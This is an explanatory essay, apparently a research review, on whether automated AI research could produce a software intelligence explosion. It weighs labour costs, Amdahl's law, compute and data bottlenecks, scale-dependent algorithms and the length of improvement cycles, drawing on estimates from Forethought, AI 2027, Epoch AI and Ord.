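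AI near human level only has to match human researchers at a similar cost, so a laboratory that spent as much on AI labour as on salaries would only double its research labour. To get the equivalent of millions of researchers, it would need AI that is far cheaper than people. AI is already cheaper on some tasks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. But if the first AI to match good researchers is expensive, it will have to spend some time making itself cheaper before laboratories can run it in large numbers.

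### Why headcount overstates the gain

Two teams that discover the same algorithm add no more to knowledge than one team. More researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds.

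Some steps in AI research must happen in order, because each stage of a training run depends on the one before. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. This is harder for copies of one model, which tend to share blind spots. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than "an Einstein and a Bohr". He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, but considers the lack of variety a severe limitation now.

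*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's report, uses a model to roughly estimate these losses. In its central case, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by about 1.23 (2^0.3). Replacing 5,000 people with 20 million AI researchers would increase headcount 4,000-fold but make progress only about 12 times as fast (4,000^0.3). The small exponent allows for duplicated effort and a fixed supply of computing power for experiments.

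Trammell thinks a laboratory can use only a limited number of researchers productively at any given moment, and that raising this limit takes research too. Even an exponent of 0.3 leaves the limit out, because it implies that more researchers always help. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI labour, the usual calculations hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating. Hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises. Better ways of coordinating AI agents could raise it considerably, so the limit makes the size of the speed-up less certain but doesn't rule out a large one.

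### When some tasks still need people

So far we have assumed that AI does all the work. Suppose instead that it does a share f of the work, s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed. A project that took one year now takes (1 − f) + f/s years. Even if AI's part became instant, the human part would still take 1 − f years, so the project can go at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast as before. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law.

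| Share of the work done by AI | Speed-up if AI is 30 times as fast | Limit if AI's part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 23 | 100 |
| 100% | 30 | None from human labour |

The argument depends on AI doing all the research mainly because a laboratory where people still do 10 percent of the work can't go more than ten times as fast, even with an unlimited number of AI researchers. Experiments can impose a similar limit even when AI does all the research, and one calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts that limit at about 30 times today's pace.

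The limit on the speed-up is less strict if tasks can partly substitute for each other. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Charles Jones of the equation for research progress), models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The result depends on the share of tasks that machines can do (f), how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold up the work. The model represents the strength of these bottlenecks by θ, a negative number that is closer to zero when tasks substitute for each other more easily. With infinitely productive machines, the limit is 1/(1 − f) raised to the power 1 + 1/|θ|. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, the power is 1 and the ordinary limit applies. If θ is −1, the power is 2, and automating 90 percent of the work allows a 100-fold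 speed-up instead of a tenfold one.

The model also implies that each further improvement in AI speeds up research less if the AI keeps doing the same tasks. A 1 percent improvement in AI raises the pace of research by 1 percent times AI's share of research spending, and that share shrinks as AI improves because the laboratory moves its money to the work that still needs people.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the limit for a different reason, which is that the list of tasks can change. Suppose researchers spend half their time choosing experiments and half carrying them out. If AI only made the choosing instant, research could go at most twice as fast. But if AI also chose experiments that taught three times as much, progress would be six times as fast, without anyone carrying out experiments faster. A laboratory might also drop a slow task, such as collecting data from people, by using data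 generated by models instead.

The limit of 1/(1 − f) applies only to how fast a laboratory can do the same research, so AI that chose experiments better than people do could get past it. AI at merely human level could still choose somewhat better by spending more time on each decision, but probably not several times better.

### Engineering, research taste and new approaches

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Implementation means writing the code, running the experiment and monitoring it. Selection means thinking of experiments, deciding which matter most and interpreting the results, a skill researchers call research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master implementation first because there is plenty of code to learn from and a program can often check whether new code works.

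For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen of them made a similar distinction, often expecting ideas to be the harder part. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical.

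If AI masters only engineering, people remain the scarce input. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate what a laboratory would gain from a "superhuman coder" that matches the best human programmer, works 30 times as fast and runs as 30 copies per human researcher. They suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster, but estimate that research becomes only about five times faster. The gains come from concentrating computing power on the best project (1.5 to 3 times), running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), wasting less computing power on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2), and designing experiments that test more at once (1.1 to 1.5). After a small deduction for the copies' shared blind spots, the estimated speedup is 5.8, which they round down to 5.

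That coder is far faster and more plentiful than "near human level" requires, so an AI that only matched human engineers at similar cost would add less. The loop also wouldn't sustain itself, because each improvement would give the laboratory more programming capacity, which it would already have in abundance, without adding to the judgement it was short of.

To estimate the value of that judgement, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times for research taste alone. These guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that a million copies of a median researcher could be a poor substitute for copies of the best one, especially when experiments are expensive and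 someone has to choose which to run.

Finding a new approach may be harder than choosing between known kinds of experiment, because nobody can quickly check whether a new approach is valuable. The PhD student who described most research ideas as mediocre also doubted that current models could produce valuable new approaches, and noted that people can't recognise them in advance either. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is a 30 percent chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a full AI researcher is a scientific problem, such as finding a way to learn from much less data, which would take people 2 to 15 years to solve without AI help. An AI that couldn't find new approaches could still improve existing methods, but it might run out of worthwhile improvements sooner.

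### The initial speed-up

Forethought defines full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. Forethought estimates that software progress would then be 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32. The *AI 2027* forecast compares progress with what people would achieve without AI's help and gives a separate figure for each level of AI ability.

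| Type of AI | Ability | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Equals the best human at coding | 5 |
| Full automation (Forethought) | Equals the human researchers it replaces | 8 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Equals the best human at all AI research | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Far better than the best human at AI research | 250 |
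| Artificial superintelligence (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | Far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

The figures of 8 and 25 are closer than they look, because Forethought's automated researchers are as good as the people they replace, while those in *AI 2027* are all as good as the best. Both estimates use a survey of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies, who imagined having 30 copies of every colleague working 30 times as fast. On average, they expected overall AI progress to be about five times as fast. Forethought and *AI 2027* both double this to estimate the speedup in software progress, assuming that half of recent progress came from growing computing power. Forethought stops at 10, while Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by 2.5 to account for the higher quality of the researchers and get about 24.

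Forethought also has higher estimates. When the same five people judged each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied that software progress would be 28 times as fast. A calculation based on how much researchers slow down with less computing power gives 21. In Forethought's economic model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times, and making them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of 15. Forethought chose a lower median, 8, because weaker AI would already have sped up research and found the easiest improvements.

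Kokotajlo and Lifland check their estimate of 25 by working through the effects in stages. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this cuts the gain from 30 to about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers triples that, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. Lack of variety among them then removes about half, leaving 26. The first step relies on informal polls, including one in which six AI safety researchers said that with a tenth of the computing power they would work at about 60 percent of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland used their own judgement to lower this to 40 percent for frontier researchers.

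*AI 2027* also multiplied separate gains together, as it had for the superhuman coder, and got a speed-up of 417, which it rejected as too high to believe. This casts some doubt on the speed-up of 5 for the coder, which came from the same method. Since Forethought and *AI 2027* share much of their evidence, their rough agreement adds little confidence. A speed-up of 2 to 32 is a reasonable range for the start of full automation, provided AI labour is as cheap and plentiful as both assume. Forethought's model gives a speed-up of only 1.23 if the labour doubles.

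The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 describe AI far above human level, so they can't be used to estimate how fast the loop starts. To get 250, Kokotajlo and Lifland take the 3.25-fold gap in research taste, apply it twice more beyond the best human, and multiply the result by 25. They get 2,000 by assuming another eightfold gain. This extrapolates eight people's opinions well outside the range of ability they have seen.

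All these figures are for software progress. If software has recently supplied half of AI progress, making software progress eight times as fast with a fixed stock of chips makes overall progress only four times as fast.

### Starting below human level

The loop can begin before AI can do every research task. An AI that does half the work can nearly double the pace, and one that does three-quarters can nearly quadruple it. But each level of automation limits how much research can speed up, so progress keeps accelerating only if AI keeps taking over what people still do. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study that models AI research and chip development together and finds that fast enough advances in automation can produce an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

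A gradual start would also make the jump in progress at full automation smaller. In one version of its model, Forethought begins with AI that makes software progress 10 percent faster and raises the boost steadily over five years until it reaches the level of full automation. Much of the acceleration then happens before AI matches people at everything. The loop starts before AI reaches human level in this version, but human labour remains a limit until then.

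The loop could instead need AI that is well above human level. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that a model reaches a "bootstrapping level" only when it can judge and rank its own answers. Sceptics in the same study thought AI would need fundamental breakthroughs to avoid getting stuck on small improvements to existing methods. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers know more about recent systems, but they have a stake in the technology's success.

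The need for superhuman skill is less of an obstacle than it seems, because AI's abilities are uneven. AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so by the time it matches good researchers at its weakest research skill, it will probably be far better than them at several others. If the weakest skill is research taste, an AI that has just reached human level at it could already be a superhuman engineer, and the laboratory would gain more from it than from extra human researchers. If AI is still well behind people at finding new approaches, the same engineering skill would speed up the work, but the laboratory would still need human researchers.

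## Whether computing power and data limit the loop

A laboratory that automated its research could multiply its researchers but not its chips. AI research is largely experimental. A researcher changes part of the training method, trains one model with the change and another without it, and compares them. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If confirming a useful idea takes a certain amount of computing power, a million researchers will soon produce more ideas than the laboratory can test, and adding another million will only increase the number of untested ideas.

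Experiments already use most of the computing power that goes into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the other 90 percent went to experiments, meaning all training that didn't directly produce a released model. They report similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. A laboratory with OpenAI's 2024 proportions would therefore gain only about a ninth more compute for experiments by cancelling its final training runs.

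AI systems that do research also need chips to run. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the size of this share at any laboratory, and they think it is probably still small. As the share grows, less compute is left for experiments unless the company adds chips.

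None of this shows how much a shortage of experiments would slow an automated laboratory. That depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, as with gas and electric heating. They are complements if it can't, as with lorries and drivers. Economists often describe both cases with the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function:

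Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Forethought applies it to AI research, where Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is labour (the amount of thinking that people and AI do), and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L all start at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how well labour and compute replace each other. With fixed compute, unlimited labour produces unlimited progress if ρ is zero or more, but the pace has a ceiling if ρ is negative.

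The ceiling follows from the formula. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K fixed at 1, only α^(1/ρ) remains. For equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32. An unlimited number of perfect researchers therefore couldn't make progress more than 32 times as fast as at the start.

| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
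|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Forethought reports that economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier used a figure for American manufacturing equivalent to −0.4, and argued that complementarity that strong would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold.

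Forethought treats α as less important, but the ceiling is very sensitive to it. With ρ still at −0.2, a weight of 0.3 on compute raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410, and a weight of two-thirds lowers it to about 8. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's weight equals its share of spending. Salaries are only about a third of the cost of developing models, so a ceiling near 8 is at least as defensible as one of 32. (The comparison is rough, because development costs also include the final training runs.)

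A ceiling still allows a large burst of progress. Suppose that A was tripling each year, that β is 0.5, and that the pace immediately jumps to 32 times its old level. A then rises about 345-fold in the first year, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. If the ceiling is 6 instead, A rises about 18-fold, which would have taken about 2.7 years. Both cases would meet the weaker standard of several years of progress compressed into one. But after the jump the pace falls, because research effort can't increase any further and ideas keep getting harder to find.

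### Evidence from the laboratories' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour and compute can replace each other in AI research itself. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

In their model, whether the loop accelerates depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, a fully automated loop accelerates whenever r is above 1, just as it does when compute is left out. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour has to exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough. The loop could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced, in which case human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill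 and Wu find that implausible.

To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A laboratory that could easily replace one with the other should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher. In a model where laboratories minimise their costs, this gives

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

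If σ is 2, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute increases compute per employee by about 20 percent.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database and training compute from Epoch AI's estimates. For wages, they used DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where they could and filled the gaps with job postings and salary websites. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They estimated σ at 2.58 from these data, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes.

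The second version of the model changes the inputs by assuming that researchers need near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments comparable in size to the company's largest training runs. The number a company can run depends on its research compute divided by its training compute. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

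The results conflict because they depend on whether the input is raw compute or a frontier-sized experiment. Companies shifted spending from wages towards compute while a unit of compute got cheaper and a frontier-sized experiment got more expensive. If the input is raw compute, its share of spending rose as its relative price fell, which suggests that it substitutes for labour. If the input is a frontier experiment, its share rose along with its relative price, which suggests that it complements labour.

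Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. You's estimate is very different, with nine times as much compute going to experiments as to final training, perhaps because the two sources define research differently. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over time. The second estimate is especially fragile because using a constant ratio means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed and putting the same training figures on both sides of the equation.

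Whitfill and Wu got the same two opposite answers in every robustness check they tried. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive, citing the quality of the data and uncertainty about whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow.

### Whether experiments must grow with the models

If better algorithms reduce the compute needed per experiment and per AI researcher at the same rate, then each time A doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. Both inputs to the CES function double, so neither limits the other, and the ceiling disappears whatever the value of ρ. Forethought uses this argument against the compute objection, and the argument is decisive if its premise is right.

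Suppose that a useful experiment has to use 1 percent as much compute as the largest training run. Better algorithms improve the experimental model and the final model equally, but they don't change how many experiments of that size the chips can run. The number of experiments stays fixed even as the number of researchers grows, so computing power still limits the pace of research.

Forethought answers that the second case doesn't fit the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but the estimates don't show a slowdown. This is a good argument as long as the measured progress came from research. If part of it came from the growth of the training runs, discovery could have slowed without anyone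 noticing.

Small experiments have also misled the field. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues used experiments to work out how developers should divide extra compute between a larger network and more training data, and recommended too little data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the recommendation in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. The two recommendations work about equally well at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but Kaplan's does worse in larger runs, where the mistake was expensive.

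Engineers at the laboratories report similar problems. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas help only at large scale. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, and became valuable only when models were much bigger.

But Gundlach and colleagues also provide evidence that careful extrapolation from small experiments can work. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design, using models of fewer than 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The Transformer's advantage still grew as they added compute. A researcher who tested both designs at several small sizes and measured how the gap changed could have seen that the Transformer deserved a larger test.

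The truth probably lies between the two versions that Whitfill and Wu tested. AI researchers could sort most ideas with small experiments but would still need some large ones to catch mistakes like Kaplan's. Their speed would depend on how many large experiments each real improvement requires, and no laboratory has published that number.

### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought has several other reasons to think that compute would hold back AI research less than machinery holds back a factory. One is that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an automated laboratory might have a thousand times as much labour per chip. Nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range, so the true ceiling could be higher or lower than 32.

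A second reason is that bottlenecks tend to weaken over time. Factories given extra workers can't use them well at first, but over the years they find methods that suit a larger workforce. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Forethought suggests that an unlimited number of AI researchers could even do an experiment's calculations themselves instead of running it, though it accepts that this isn't practical. An AI's thinking also runs on chips, and it would use vastly more computing power than the experiment it replaced, so AI labour can save computing power only by making experiments smaller, fewer or more informative.

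The four savings that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman coder multiply to only 18, even at the top of their ranges. Based on its own analysis and conversations with AI researchers, Forethought considers a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. To get well past 18, the AI would have to choose better experiments than people do.

That makes research taste the most promising way around the limit. The economic estimates leave it out because they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. How much it could help depends on how predictable experimental results are. If experts often can't tell in advance which ideas will work at scale, even a much better researcher will have to run many of the same tests.

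Forethought finally argues that only one route to improving AI has to work. If new network designs need huge experiments, AI could concentrate on the software that lets models use tools, or on training data. This makes a complete standstill unlikely, but the easiest route may not lead all the way to far superhuman AI.

Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that which value is right would hardly matter until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. This understates the effect, because with 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. At a third of the speed, a six-month takeoff would take a year and a half, which is no longer a hard takeoff.

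Its overall estimate, in May 2025, was a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress would raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In the Epoch AI post, Ho puts the chance of a rise of that size at about 15 percent and expects strong compute bottlenecks. Both figures are personal judgements.

Formal models often leave out these limits. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds a software-driven explosion in 49 percent of simulations, but the model explicitly excludes shortages of compute for experiments and training, and covers only the chips that run the AIs doing the research. Even these chips can hold back the loop, because an AI that learns to do more research tasks has to spread the same chips over all of them. Anyone who thinks experiments are a serious bottleneck should therefore put the probability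 of a software-driven explosion below 49 percent.

### Progress that depends on scale

Besides compute for experiments, compute for large training runs could limit the loop. Some algorithms save a lot of compute only at that scale, so past algorithmic progress may have depended on training runs getting larger.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to account for a well-known estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because the gains overlapped, all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate figures.

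They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to match a fairly weak model, and 29 times as much to match a stronger one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the early Transformer. The Chinchilla correction multiplies this by 3.7 at that scale, and improvements that help equally at every size multiply it by about 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the total comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes whose value grows with compute.

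For models trained with about 10^16 calculations, roughly a millionth of the 2023 level, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold. Over the same 11 years, that is about 1.3 times a year, compared with 2.1 at the frontier. The simple calculation that gives r = 1 for threefold yearly progress would give an r of only about a quarter for 1.3-fold progress. That is too pessimistic for a laboratory that stopped adding chips today, since it would still have a very large amount of compute, but it shows how much the estimates of r could depend on growing compute.

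The choice of baseline can also make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't. If a laboratory trained the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute each time, its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. A self-improving AI needs new gains over the models it already has, and a comparison with an old baseline can't measure those.

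Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the larger totals from the first version of the paper to calculate that, with fixed compute, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that progress would still have come from one change, the Transformer. According to the notes, the paper may understate the role of scale. The paper's figure for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, is a twofold gain at every size, whereas other studies have found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with compute.

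The study by Gundlach and colleagues is good evidence that growing compute accounts for part of the measured progress, but it doesn't show how large that part is today. The biggest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 calculations, so applying the result to 2023 means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. Their experiments don't cover data quality, reasoning models or anything introduced after 2023. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his February 2026 post without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if scale was the main cause.

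### If training compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what scale-dependence could do to the loop. The usual assumption is that capability, C, equals algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, C = A · T. Their alternative is

C = min(A, T) · T,

where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to take advantage of them. With T fixed at 1,000, in arbitrary units, the two formulas give:

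| A | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 1 million |

In the second model, capability cannot exceed T². Once a laboratory reached that limit, it could keep finding better algorithms but would gain no capability from them until it had more chips. Doubling T would then quadruple capability at once. The two models give identical results until capability reaches the limit, so a loop could speed up normally and then stall without warning.

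Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the real limit is so strict. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could look for such methods, though nobody knows how much they would find. Academic groups with few chips already do this to some extent.

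Scale-dependence could even help the loop. Forethought suggests in its notes that each increase in compute makes a new set of algorithms worth finding. If AI took over research just after compute had grown rapidly, it might start with a large supply of undiscovered improvements. This is speculative, and it would make the result depend on when automation happened. The first improvements would come quickly, but the supply would still run down if compute stopped growing.

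### Data

Better training data can also reduce the compute a model needs, and most estimates count this as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. As Ho summarises the argument, developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic (model-written) data, aimed at the skills they want a model to have. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

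Ho's clearest example of a large gain is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance while using about 3 percent of the compute used to train it. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and copying a model doesn't produce one better than the best already available. In the loop, distillation could allow more AI researchers to run on the same compute without making them smarter.

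It is unclear whether better data explains most of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which one carefully prepared dataset was reportedly 10 times as efficient as earlier ones, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Some of the studies Ho reviews try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. He isn't sure that better data and growing scale, even combined, account for the measured rate.

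If Millidge is right, the loop could avoid some of the limits on compute but would need a steady supply of better data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text probably gives a one-time gain, since a laboratory can remove the rubbish only once. Data for post-training is more promising because AI can help produce it. Much of it consists of practice tasks with built-in checks, called reinforcement learning environments. An AI can write a programming problem and tests for the answer, let a model attempt it thousands of times, and reward the attempts that pass, without anyone having to collect examples or mark the results.

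AI can produce its own training signal in fields where a program can check answers quickly and with little computing power, such as software, mathematics and the tuning of code for particular chips. New research directions and network designs can't be checked this way, so evaluating them still takes expert judgement or a large experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up the optimisation of existing systems more than the search for new designs.

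Amdahl's law also limits what progress on checkable tasks alone can achieve. If AI can improve only one of two training steps that each use half the compute, overall efficiency can at most double. Some checkable tasks also leave little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

Practice tasks also use compute, because the model has to generate every attempt. How much a model learns from them may also depend on its size. According to Forethought's notes, a model must succeed at least occasionally before there is anything to reward, and small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could still make rapid gains in programming and mathematics, since today's models already succeed often enough to learn from their own attempts. For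 skills that no program can check, it would depend on experiments and data from people.

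## How long each cycle takes and where the gains end

Even with plenty of chips and data, a laboratory has to wait for its improvements to take effect. An AI researcher that discovers a better training method doesn't become any smarter itself. The gain comes only when a model trained with the new method starts doing research. Ord uses the term "generation time" for one full turn of this self-improvement loop, from an AI making an improvement to the improved AI doing research. He borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

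| What AI improves | Rough time for one turn |
|---|---|
| The scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, notes and instructions) | Seconds to hours |
| Post-training | Shorter than pretraining, but getting longer |
| Pretraining | Three months or more |
| Chips | Years |
| The successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips | Decades |

The shortest cycles each change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A model could rewrite its own scaffold hundreds of times in a day, but Ord thinks the gains would quickly run out if the model itself stayed the same. The whole loop therefore probably depends on slower cycles, especially pretraining.

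Training takes up only part of the time between one frontier model and the next. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a frontier training run takes about three months, while successive frontier models are one to two years apart.

### Growth in steps

In the continuous growth equation used so far, every gain in algorithmic efficiency speeds up research immediately. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, for example, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months and the ninth takes about two weeks, which is too short for a three-month training run. A laboratory could save up several doublings for one run, but the old model would have to find all of them, because the new one wouldn't be available until the run finished.

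Ord replaces the continuous equation with one that moves in steps. If Aₙ is the AI's ability after n turns of the loop, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where f(Aₙ) is the improvement that an AI of that ability makes in one turn. Take f(A) = A². In the continuous version, ability reaches infinity on a definite date. In steps, starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, yet every value is finite. If each turn takes three months, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date, so ability can't reach infinity by then, however much each turn adds.

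To get there, the turns have to become shorter, and fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Ord proves a theorem about this. If Tₙ is the length of the nth turn and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings, then

A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite,

where each sum runs over all the turns. If the lengths add up to an infinite time, only finitely many turns happen before any date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite total, ability never exceeds its starting level plus that total, even after infinitely many turns. When both conditions hold, the AI completes infinitely many turns by a fixed date and passes every finite level before it.

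Even enormous gains per cycle can't produce a singularity, in the mathematical sense of A reaching infinity at a finite time, if the cycles shorten too slowly. If the cycles last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their lengths add up to infinity, so there is no singularity even if every cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth cycle lasts 1/n^1.01 years instead, a singularity occurs even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A. But it would take about 100 years to arrive, because that is the sum of the cycle lengths.

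The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a much faster case in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so they need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

In what Ord treats as an instructive toy model, computing speed would become infinite after four years. But real chip progress has needed more and more researchers and money, and a factory needs time to make a new generation of chips no matter how fast the designers think.

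### A floor under the cycle

If no turn in Solomonoff's case can take less than three months, the turns last 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on. After four years, computers have doubled in speed five times, so they are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed grows 16-fold each year. The doublings no longer speed up, but they come eight times as often as at the start.

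Ord finds such a floor particularly likely and thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Human researchers first produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, the turns get shorter and the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential. Once the turns can't get any shorter, growth continues at a steady, much higher rate, provided each turn improves the AI by the same proportion. (If each turn added only a fixed amount, ability would rise linearly.) Finally, the improvements run out and the curve flattens.

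A takeoff can be hard without a mathematical singularity. Going from human level to far superhuman requires a finite gain, and steady exponential growth can produce that gain in months if the rate is high enough. Ord points out that running today's research process ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

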